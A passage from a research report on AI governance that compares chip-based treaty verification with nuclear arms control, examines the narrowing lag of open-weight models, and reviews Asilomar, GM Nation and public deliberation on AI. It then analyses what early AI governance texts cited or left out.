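Inspectors may not need to understand an AI system if they can track the hardware that produced it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular buyers, officials can measure computing power, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear suppliers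 control has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

Sastry and colleagues compared the chips used to train AI models with uranium, and credited the nuclear precedent. Miners produce uranium ore, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Similarly, factories produce chips, which data centres use to train models, some of which may be dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive enough for outsiders to monitor. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself.

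| Role in the process | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Uranium | Data |
| Machine | Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Site | Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Product | Enriched uranium | Trained model |
| Making a second copy of the product | Requires more uranium and more enrichment | Requires copying a file |

The last row matters most for arms control. A state that steals the design of a nuclear bomb still has to produce the uranium for every weapon it builds, but someone who steals a trained model avoids the most expensive part of the work. Running thousands of copies at once would still take a lot of chips.

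Baker built on work by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit to describe how chips could help verify a treaty. Governments would require advanced chips to contain a mechanism such as an activity log that shows if anyone has tampered with it. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that the mechanisms were intact. They could then use the logs to see whether a developer had broken the rules on large training runs.

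Inspectors could test a random sample of chips instead of examining every one. Suppose a developer disables the logs on 500 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre. If inspectors test 60 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disabled log ($1 - 0.95^{60}$). If the developer disables only 50, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, but 50 chips are of little use for a very large training run. Sampling therefore works best against large violations, which matter most. It can't reveal a secret data centre. To find one, governments would have to compare the number of chips that factories sold with the number that inspectors could locate.

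The hardware approach also avoids the problem of low distinguishability. If a treaty covers every training run above a certain size, inspectors don't need to know whether the purpose is military. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report took the same approach to plants that made bomb material. But such a treaty would require governments to restrict valuable civilian work as well.

High integration remains a problem, because a data centre may hold secrets from hundreds of companies and several government departments. Baker replied that nuclear inspectors had worked close to very sensitive objects. Under the New START treaty of 2010, Russia and the United States opened the front ends of their missiles but put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. He thought that researchers could develop similar protection for AI chips, and that inspections would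 cost about the same as the nuclear material inspections that states already accept, or less.

He concluded that, with enough preparation, each foreseeable obstacle would be no worse than one that nuclear negotiators had overcome. Much of the argument depends on that preparation. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable methods that protect privacy, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Nuclear negotiators overcame the comparable obstacles in different treaties, so their success does not show that governments could overcome all of them at once.

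A log may also show how much computing a developer used without showing whether the resulting model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A treaty based on hardware would therefore have to use the size of a training run as a rough measure of the model's danger.

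That substitute gets worse as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose a dangerous ability takes $C$ operations to train today, a treaty covers runs of more than $T$ operations, and better methods halve the number needed every $h$ months. Developers can train the ability without breaking the treaty after

$$h \log_2\left(\frac{C}{T}\right) \text{ months.}$$

If a dangerous ability takes four times as many operations as a treaty's limit, and the number required halves every eight months, the treaty stops covering that ability after 16 months. Officials could keep lowering the limit, but each time they would have to inspect more data centres and restrict more harmless work. Sastry and colleagues accepted that controls on computing would become less effective, and thought the controls might be useful mainly for allowing time to develop defences. They also conceded that inspectors cannot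 detect chips by radiation, that some dangerous specialised models need little computing, and that nuclear history has no equivalent to the public release of a trained model.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download an open-weight model, change it and run it without the developer's permission. The more closely these models follow the best closed ones, the shorter the delay that controls on chips can impose.

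Several estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months on cyberattacks and other computer security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

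*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, measuring how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. This estimate and the earlier ones use different tests, so they do not form a trend. The British institute's comparison with its own earlier results is better evidence that the gap has narrowed. The estimates also cover only released models, and the gap with unreleased models could be larger.

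Even seven months is very short by the standards of arms control. After the discovery of Iraq's programme, the IAEA and its members took about six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, and many states took years more to accept it. If governments began negotiating when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, an open-weight model with the same ability would probably be available long before they finished.

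This has already affected how some people think about cyberattacks. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users, and agreed because open-weight models were catching up. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports his view. According to the report, one such model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

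He is probably right about abilities that open-weight models already have, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. His argument is weaker for abilities that no model has yet. Companies that publish weights also need large data centres to train their models, and the leading companies are in China and the United States. An agreement between those two governments could cover both the training and the release of such models.

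Arms control for AI would have to work almost perfectly, because a developer that publishes a dangerous model gives it to everyone, including states and criminals that could never have trained it. A state that secretly builds a few nuclear weapons breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it does not give those weapons to anyone else.

### Lessons that do not depend on inspection

If controls on chips fail, some nuclear experience may still be useful. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, drew three lessons from that experience in a 2019 article on military AI. He did not treat all competition over AI as an arms race, because most AI is not a weapon.

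His first lesson is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Only ten states are widely believed to have built nuclear weapons, though many more could have. Norms are part of the reason, but it is hard to say how much they contributed, because alliances, inspections and expense also discouraged governments.

Maas also argued that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. The best-known example is the scientists' campaign against missile defence, though its effect on Soviet leaders remains uncertain.

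His remaining lesson is about "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults can combine in unforeseen ways. In November 1979, for example, computers at the American air defence headquarters displayed a training exercise as a real Soviet missile attack. Maas concluded that a promise to keep military AI under "meaningful human control" would not be enough, because the person in charge may have only minutes to decide and may see only the machine's output.

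This is the most useful of the three for AI, because it depends on how complex systems fail rather than on how closely a model resembles a bomb. It is also a problem for Vaynman and Volpe's proposal to regulate behaviour, because the threat of punishment cannot deter accidents, even if it may deter a government from attacking.

### What would settle the dispute

A realistic trial of chip-based inspection would be the most informative test. Sastry and colleagues recommended pilot studies and pointed to a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to show that verification was feasible. In a trial for AI, one team could run a data centre and break the rules at times unknown to the inspectors, while another team used the inspectors' access to try to steal secrets. The results would support Baker's optimism if the inspectors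 caught most of the large violations and the second team learned nothing valuable, or Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism if the inspectors could catch violations only by seeing the secrets.

Governments would also need to know how many chips they could account for. They could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips that inspectors found, and test whether an independent team could assemble a large data centre undetected. A small unexplained shortfall would not matter much if dangerous training runs needed a hundred thousand chips, but it could be decisive if they needed only a thousand.

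The gap between open and closed models would show how much time such controls could provide. The best measure is how long a specific dangerous ability takes to reach a model that anyone can download, since an average over many tests may hide that delay. If the delay stayed at a few months even after governments restricted chips or releases, hardware controls would offer little protection, but if it grew to several years, they could do much of what controls on uranium have done.

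Whether states reach an agreement will be harder to interpret. If China and the United States accepted inspections of large training runs and kept to the agreement for several years, that would show that Vaynman and Volpe were wrong to call the obstacles insurmountable. If they signed nothing, the technology might not be the reason, because governments also refuse verifiable agreements they do not want.

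## When to act, and who should decide

Arms control and scientist diplomacy both depend on small groups. A few officials and technical advisers negotiated nuclear weapons treaties, and a similar group would negotiate any treaty on AI chips. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) want to involve many more people and, because of the Collingridge dilemma, to involve them while designers can still change how a technology works.

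A small group can act fast. Its members understand the danger, and in private they can concede points they would have to defend in public. Official negotiators, unlike a citizens' panel, can commit a government. But the secrecy of the 1940s also left officials badly misinformed. The case for wider participation is that whoever frames the question largely decides the answer. Experts tend to ask about risks they know how to measure, and many of them benefit if the work goes on.

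Acting early and consulting widely don't always go together. Molecular biologists drew up rules for genetic engineering in 1975, when the technique was only a few years old, but they consulted few outsiders. Britain consulted thousands of people about genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003, but by then American farmers had been growing them for years.

### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the hybrid into living *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into laboratory workers. Berg consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

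The next year Herbert Boyer described a much easier method at a scientific conference, whose participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how Berg and seven colleagues met for a day in April 1974. They agreed that scientists should put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. They disagreed about experiments with random fragments of animal DNA, which covered a much wider range of work. Some also thought that asking for a pause infringed scientists' right to choose their own research.

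Their public letter of July 1974 had no legal force, but biologists everywhere complied, including some who disagreed with it. One company that sold enzymes for cutting DNA enclosed a notice forbidding customers to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox virus from a London laboratory had killed two people the year before, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments.

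### Who went to Asilomar

The pause was supposed to last until an international meeting could assess the risks. That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people doing or planning the research, people chosen by the session chairs, and experts on the hazards. Apart from the journalists, hardly anyone came from outside science. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, the lawyer Green recalls being one of five non-scientists invited.

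The organisers did invite Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. He couldn't attend and suggested a younger member, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists.

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. They asked how to do the research safely, leaving aside whether anyone should do it. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore later said the meeting had succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions.

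Even so, the organisers expected the meeting to end without agreement. Berg recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested sorting experiments by risk and matching precautions to each level, because participants then no longer had to choose between a complete ban and no rules. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening a law professor alarmed many participants by explaining how liable they might be if their research harmed anyone. The next day they insisted on a vote, which the organisers had hoped to avoid, and approved the recommendations by a large majority.

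The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, entry for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
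| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, organisms rigorously tested for their inability to spread |

Some experiments were too dangerous even for the highest level of containment. Scientists were to put off work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

### How the rules loosened

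The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant. The guidelines did not bind companies, but companies generally followed them. For some experiments, the guidelines required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

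The participants at Asilomar had expected to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records how quickly this happened. The NIH issued a looser version of its guidelines in December 1978. In January 1980 it reduced the precautions for many experiments with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

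### Two verdicts on Asilomar

MIRI commissioned *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) to check the usual story that scientists foresaw a danger and prevented it. Grace admired how scientists had used social pressure alone to organise a pause that required sacrifices. The precautions also made laboratories safer, because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes properly. But her verdict was mixed, because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent and nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked against real ones.

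Grace used an example to show how much the benefit of safer procedures depends on the kind of danger. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. If it causes stomach aches, people get half as many. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, the average time until that escape rises from one month to two.

She also found that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safer than other people's, and that many wanted to avoid outside regulation. Timing was the biggest difference in her comparison with AI. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, and Baltimore remembered little discussion of dangers five or more years away. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that experts will prepare for distant risks.

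*CRISPR Democracy* (2015), by Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut in *Issues in Science and Technology*, was much more critical. It argued that the biologists had decided for everyone which questions mattered by treating risk as the accidental escape of dangerous organisms. Senator Edward Kennedy had complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The conference largely ignored patents, farmers' livelihoods and organisms that companies would release on purpose. Those subjects later dominated the conflict over GM crops, in which protesters destroyed field trials and governments restricted imports.

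Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility*, an essay for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, that the meeting's legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation, not its rules. On this view, later scientists inherited the habit of defining the question themselves, and kept it even after they had dropped the precautions.

The criticism is persuasive about who set the agenda, but less so about what a broader agenda would have achieved. The summary statement did warn of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, though it proposed almost nothing to prevent them. A public debate in 1975 would have come about twenty years before companies sold GM crops widely. Its participants could not have anticipated mad cow disease, which damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators just as the crops arrived.

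Biological weapons are a better example of a serious omission. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered such use. The Soviet Union was then violating that convention with a secret programme that used genetic engineering. But finding the programme would have taken inspectors or spies, so inviting more citizens to Asilomar would not have helped.

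### The citizens' board in Cambridge

Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* argues that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how the United States came to govern recombinant DNA. In June 1976, on the evening officials announced the NIH guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. The city then set up a review board, made up mostly of non-scientists, and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules.

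The board met in public twice a week that autumn. Researchers explained their plans, and supporters of competing safety rules debated them. In February 1977 the city council unanimously adopted rules stricter than the NIH's, with a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. Cambridge went on to become a centre of the biotechnology industry, which Aidinoff and Kaiser credit partly to the trust that the process built. The universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, but Cambridge shows that lay people with real power over research will not necessarily stop it.

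National decisions about recombinant DNA research also came to involve more people from outside biology. Between 1976 and 1979, Congress considered twelve bills to regulate the research but passed none, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts. In December 1978, the NIH added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. NIH director Donald Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not understand the science, but later decided that they helped to calm the politics.

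### Asilomar and AI

The Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 AI researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar in January 2017, deliberately evoking the 1975 conference there. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. These included cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and avoidance of an arms race in autonomous weapons. The agenda was broader than in 1975, covering military use and the sharing of economic benefits, but the participants were again mostly experts. Those who signed the principles also committed themselves to less than the biologists had. The biologists had named particular experiments and precautions, which the NIH could make conditions of its grants, whereas no funder could enforce the 2017 principles on AI companies.

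In March 2023 the institute cited the principles in an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The biologists' pause had lasted about seven months, but the leading AI companies did not pause. Grace's study helps explain the difference by quoting the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought that Asilomar had benefited from a small field and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus harder today. Berg similarly advised publicly funded scientists to reach agreement before commercial interests become involved, but by 2023 those interests were already involved in AI.

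In February 2025, some 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Their themes included AI, biological weapons and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory. The organisers of the 1975 meeting there had excluded weapons from discussion and given little attention to the deliberate release of organisms.

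### GM Nation

Britain tried the opposite approach in 2003 with a national debate called GM Nation. The government promised to consider lay views alongside expert advice when it decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An independent steering board ran the debate and had to fight for a longer timetable and twice the original budget. Michael Meacher, who had been environment minister until that June, told the Open University that the government had not really wanted many people to take part.

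Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form between 3 June and 18 July. *GM crops?* (McCarthy, 2003) reported 675 meetings, and *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan) put attendance at 8,000 or more. People submitted about 37,000 forms. The board also set up ten discussion groups, which excluded anyone who already knew a lot about GM crops or had been active in the controversy. Each group met at the start of the debate and again at the end, according to the Open University's account of the design.

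More than half of the participants in the debate said that Britain should never introduce GM crops. News reports presented this as the country's view, including a BBC report that the campaign site GMWatch copied as *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003). But the participants had selected themselves. The debate's official evaluators commissioned a separate opinion survey just afterwards and found that 36 per cent of people opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

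A modest difference in motivation could produce a gap this large. If 36 people in 100 are opposed, and opponents are twice as likely as everyone else to send in a form, their share of the forms is

$$\frac{2 \times 36}{2 \times 36 + 64} \approx 53\%.$$

Collecting more forms would not correct this, because the extra forms would have the same bias. But self-selection does not explain everything, since the board also found that people became more sceptical as they learned more, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*.

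The debate's effect on policy is hard to isolate. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and chose to judge each crop separately. It opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape after farm trials found that the way farmers managed these crops harmed wildlife, and it approved one type of maize with conditions. Bayer, which made the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Most participants got the result they wanted, at least for a time, but the farm trials explain the government's decisions at least as well as the debate does. The trial results came out in October 2003, too late for the public meetings to discuss them. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the official evaluators, called the debate innovative but found important flaws in it.

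### Public deliberation on AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

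Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests. The experiment went further than most consultations because it tested what the public's advice would change. However, in 2024 Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to those for its Claude 3 models. Participants voted on statements but could not reply to one another, so they had much less chance to deliberate than the citizens in Danish consensus conferences. Anthropic also chose the question and decided what to adopt.

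Belgium used a more traditional method while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. In early 2024 it brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI and make recommendations to European leaders. But negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act the previous December, so the panel could hope to influence how officials applied the law, but not what was in it.

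### Timing, legitimacy and effect

In these cases, the public's influence depended more on who had to respond than on how many people took part. The Cambridge board was far smaller than GM Nation, but the city council could ban the research, so scientists had to satisfy the council. The British government had promised only to consider people's views, and Anthropic could ignore any of the public's input. Early participation therefore achieves little unless someone with power over the technology agrees in advance to act on the results, or at least to explain any refusal.

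Random selection makes a panel more representative than an open meeting, but it doesn't let the panel set its own agenda. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut criticised public engagement exercises as one-off consultations whose organisers fix the terms of debate and seldom reach poor or excluded people. They preferred a process that returns to the original question as experience accumulates. The NIH partly did this by publishing proposals and holding open meetings before each revision of its guidelines, although the experts had already settled the original question.

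Experts and the public can also divide the work. Citizens can decide in advance which risks are acceptable and who should bear them, while specialists handle a newly discovered software flaw or negotiate with a rival state. A small group could then act quickly without setting its own limits. This works less well when a danger appears that nobody has discussed, and even experts may have only months to prepare for some dangers in AI.

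The evidence on all this is thin. Rowe et al. (2008) complain in *Analysis of a normative framework* that few people evaluate public engagement. Even careful evaluations usually lack a comparison, such as a similar city that had no citizens' board. Sponsors could cheaply provide part of one by publishing the decision they intend to make before hearing the public's advice, then the decision they make afterward. No evaluation can show whether Asilomar's rules would have prevented harm, because the organisms they were meant to contain proved harmless.

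## What early AI governance cited, and what it reinvented

When AI governance researchers published their first agenda and reading lists in 2018, scholars in several fields had been arguing about dangerous technologies for decades. The references in those texts show which of these arguments the researchers thought newcomers should know.

### The notes in Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda has 118 numbered notes. In the count below, which is new to this report, a note belongs to a tradition if it cites at least one source mainly about that tradition's subject. A note can belong to two traditions, and the count excludes works that appear only in the main text. Another reader might classify a few notes differently.

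| Tradition | Notes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strategy, arms control and atomic history | 8 | The IAEA's statute; a book on nuclear accidents |
| Scientists in diplomacy | 2, both also counted above | Grace on Szilard; Adler on arms control experts |
| Cybersecurity and cyber norms | 3, two also counted above | Nye; Borghard and Lonergan |
| Accidents in complex systems | 2, one also counted above | Perrow |
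| STS | 0 | |
| Technology assessment | 0 | |
| Internet governance | 0 | |

Because of the overlaps, the older traditions account for only ten notes in total. Nearly half of the 118 notes cite work on AI itself, such as papers on machine learning, AI safety and the speed of progress. About ten cite economics research, and roughly a fifth cite nothing and only explain a point or thank a colleague. Dafoe cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in eight notes, and work on nuclear weapons or arms control in the same number.

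The zeros are more reliable than the other figures, which depend more on judgement. The closest work to STS that Dafoe cited was a history of penicillin, which he used to show how slowly people can recognise an important invention. He cited the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, but only for its measurements of AI progress. The first row, however, could rise to nine if it included his own paper with Ben Garfinkel on the balance between attack and defence.

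A count of notes is also a poor measure of how much each source mattered. Five of the eight notes on nuclear weapons and arms control appear consecutively in the few pages about races and how to end them. Those pages contain the four institutional models, two of which Dafoe took directly from atomic history. Arms control was the main influence on that part of the agenda, even though it accounts for a small share of the notes.

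### Reasons for leaving things out

An agenda about extreme risks has to be selective. Dafoe explained that such risks often need early attention and that markets are less likely to address them. He also acknowledged that he was covering topics beyond his expertise and invited specialists to write short reviews of whatever he had neglected. A defender of the agenda could add that nuclear war is a more obvious precedent for a catastrophe than the standard STS cases, such as the tomato harvester.

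This defence explains why the agenda omits food labelling, but it is less convincing about STS, because Dafoe raised questions that STS scholars had studied closely. He wanted institutions to commit early, while the stakes were fairly low, to the principles they would need later. That is close to one half of the Collingridge dilemma, but his note cites a paper he had written with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn. He also gave bans on genetically modified crops as an example of the power of public opinion, and wanted researchers to anticipate reactions that might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation". STS scholars had spent years studying the conflict over these crops and often concluded that the objectors had good reasons, a possibility that a newcomer who read only the agenda would not have learned to consider.

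Dafoe had trained in STS and published in one of its journals, so he knew the field he left out. He may have thought it had little to offer on races between great powers, or that his readers would not find it useful. Either would be a defensible reason, but he gave none, and readers without his training could not know that he had left the field out by choice.

Dafoe did want AI governance researchers to learn from political scientists and economists, and to recruit them, "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". He noted that these scholars already studied how to build governments that resist both tyranny and domination by a majority. The section containing this advice has no notes, so readers had to find the literature themselves. It belongs to the part of the agenda on ideal governance, which Dafoe admitted was the least developed.

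### Zwetsloot's reading list

Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018), published a month before the agenda, gave newcomers a longer list of readings on AI and international security. It grew out of a two-week research course at Yale that May, which concentrated on arms control and arms races. The section on arms control has 28 main entries and the one on arms races has 27, eight of them from economics. Shorter lists cover technologies that people compare with AI, including five entries on cyber and four on biotechnology.

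One entry on the syllabus is an article from an STS journal by Kai-Henrik Barth about how nuclear test ban talks changed seismology. Another is by Rebecca Slayton, but it is about attack and defence in cyberspace, not the computing dispute over Star Wars, which she has also written about. The syllabus has no section on STS, technology assessment or internet governance.

Zwetsloot wrote that his list leaned heavily towards Western perspectives and covered little of domestic politics, economic competition or long-term international governance. He did not mention STS among the gaps, but a syllabus on international security would not normally include much of it. On analogies, he thought it more useful to compare one specific problem across technologies, such as how to verify agreements on AI and on biotechnology, than to say that AI is like electricity.

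The two texts come from the same small circle. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked each other for comments and recommended each other's work, so the texts' shared emphasis on arms control is weaker evidence about the whole field than it would be if the lists were independent.

### What public policy documents left out

Ulnicane and colleagues studied a much wider debate, analysing 49 policy documents on AI that governments, international organisations, consultancies and other groups in Europe and the United States published from 2016 to 2018. They chose documents about AI policy in general and excluded those about a single sector or about ethical principles alone. Only one of the 49, the report on malicious uses of AI by Brundage and colleagues, came from Dafoe's institute in Oxford. The study's conclusions are therefore about public policy debate and do not show what the researchers around Oxford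 had read.

Ulnicane and colleagues concluded that discussions of AI had drawn little on what scholars had learned about governing other emerging technologies. A 2016 study for the European Parliament even argued that information technology, the internet and mobile phones could not serve as a starting point for thinking about AI. Other documents used history selectively. The consultancy Accenture, for example, cited the internet as evidence that a basic technology can serve everyone, without mentioning surveillance or people who lack access. Several documents referred to responsible innovation in passing, but only one, from the engineers' association IEEE, discussed work on it in depth.

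Many documents also promoted ethics codes but urged caution about regulation, warning that rules might be premature because nobody could define AI clearly or predict what it would do. They rarely raised the same doubts about codes, although a vague definition of AI would make a code vague too.

From research on other technologies, Ulnicane and colleagues drew six lessons for AI:

1. Governments should make decisions together with companies and civil society, and make sure that business does not dominate.
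2. States can do more than correct market failures. They can reduce harm, help the public take part and mediate between competing interests.
3. Policy should address problems such as climate change and inequality as well as economic growth.
4. Countries should collaborate on research instead of treating AI as a race that one of them will win.
5. AI ethics should learn from computing ethics instead of relying on principles from medicine.
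6. Developers and policymakers should use responsible innovation to go beyond statements of principle.

Medical ethicists mostly assume that research is worth doing, because it aims to cure disease, and concentrate on protecting patients. But people often disagree about whether an AI product is worth having at all. Scholars of computing had discussed such questions since the 1950s and had their own journals and conferences by the 1980s.

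The claim that the documents made little use of earlier knowledge is plausible, but Ulnicane and colleagues did not count the documents' citations of earlier work. Their own examples include some borrowing, such as proposals for AI bodies modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the physics laboratory CERN. They also work at a university centre for computing and social responsibility, so their last two lessons recommend their own specialities. That is a reason to check those lessons against other experts' views.

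Dafoe hardly needed the fourth lesson, since his agenda devotes several pages to avoiding a race. The last two lessons apply much better, because none of the agenda's 118 notes cites the literature on computing ethics or responsible innovation.

### Differential technological development

Comparing particular ideas with their predecessors helps identify what early AI governance reinvented, which citations alone cannot show. One possible reinvention is differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term, though not the concept, to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

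The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually build all of them. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in 14, and each undefended year carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of a disaster before the defence arrives is about 19 per cent ($1 - 0.95^4$). If funders bring the defence forward by two years and delay the dangerous technology by one, only one undefended year remains, and the chance falls to 5 per cent.

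People had thought along these lines long before 2002. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists, a school of ancient Chinese thinkers who tried to make wars of aggression impractical by teaching cities to defend themselves. Scholars of innovation had also studied how to change the direction of technical progress. In 1977 the economist Richard Nelson examined why a country that could send people to the Moon had made so little progress on the problems of its poor city neighborhoods. In 1998 René Kemp, Johan Schot and Remco Hoogma proposed that governments protect promising sustainable technologies from full market competition while people learned to use and improve them.

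These scholars and Bostrom agreed that societies can influence which technologies advance. But Bostrom cared mainly about whether a defence arrives before the danger, and Nelson about whose problems get attention. So "reinvented" describes the broad idea of steering innovation better than Bostrom's specific point about timing.

The two literatures had little contact for about twenty years, until Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Dafoe and Sandberg, brought them together in *Differential technology development* (2022). When they announced the preprint, they said that people had discussed the concept fairly widely, "but within a limited community". The subtitle of one version called the concept "a responsible innovation principle". They observed that responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, whereas they wanted to use the effects that technologies have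 on one another. Their main example is low-emission energy, which reduces the damage from fossil fuels by replacing them.

In a revised version, Sandbrink and colleagues more modestly described the approach as one way to generate options, which people would then judge more broadly, and said it could not replace responsible innovation. For the journal version, they dropped Bostrom's term from the title and called the approach *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They acknowledged that it works only if someone can anticipate a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and judged that both are sometimes possible. Collingridge had been much more doubtful that anyone could anticipate a technology's effects.

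Both fields lost something by working separately for so long. The calculation above leaves out who decides that a technology is dangerous, and who goes without its benefits during the extra year of delay. STS scholars had asked such questions for decades, but they had said less about how one technology can make another safer. A panel that reviews a single project, as the SPICE panel did, may never consider whether faster work on something else would reduce the risk more.

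### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. It released larger versions in May and August. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers who studied the risks. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

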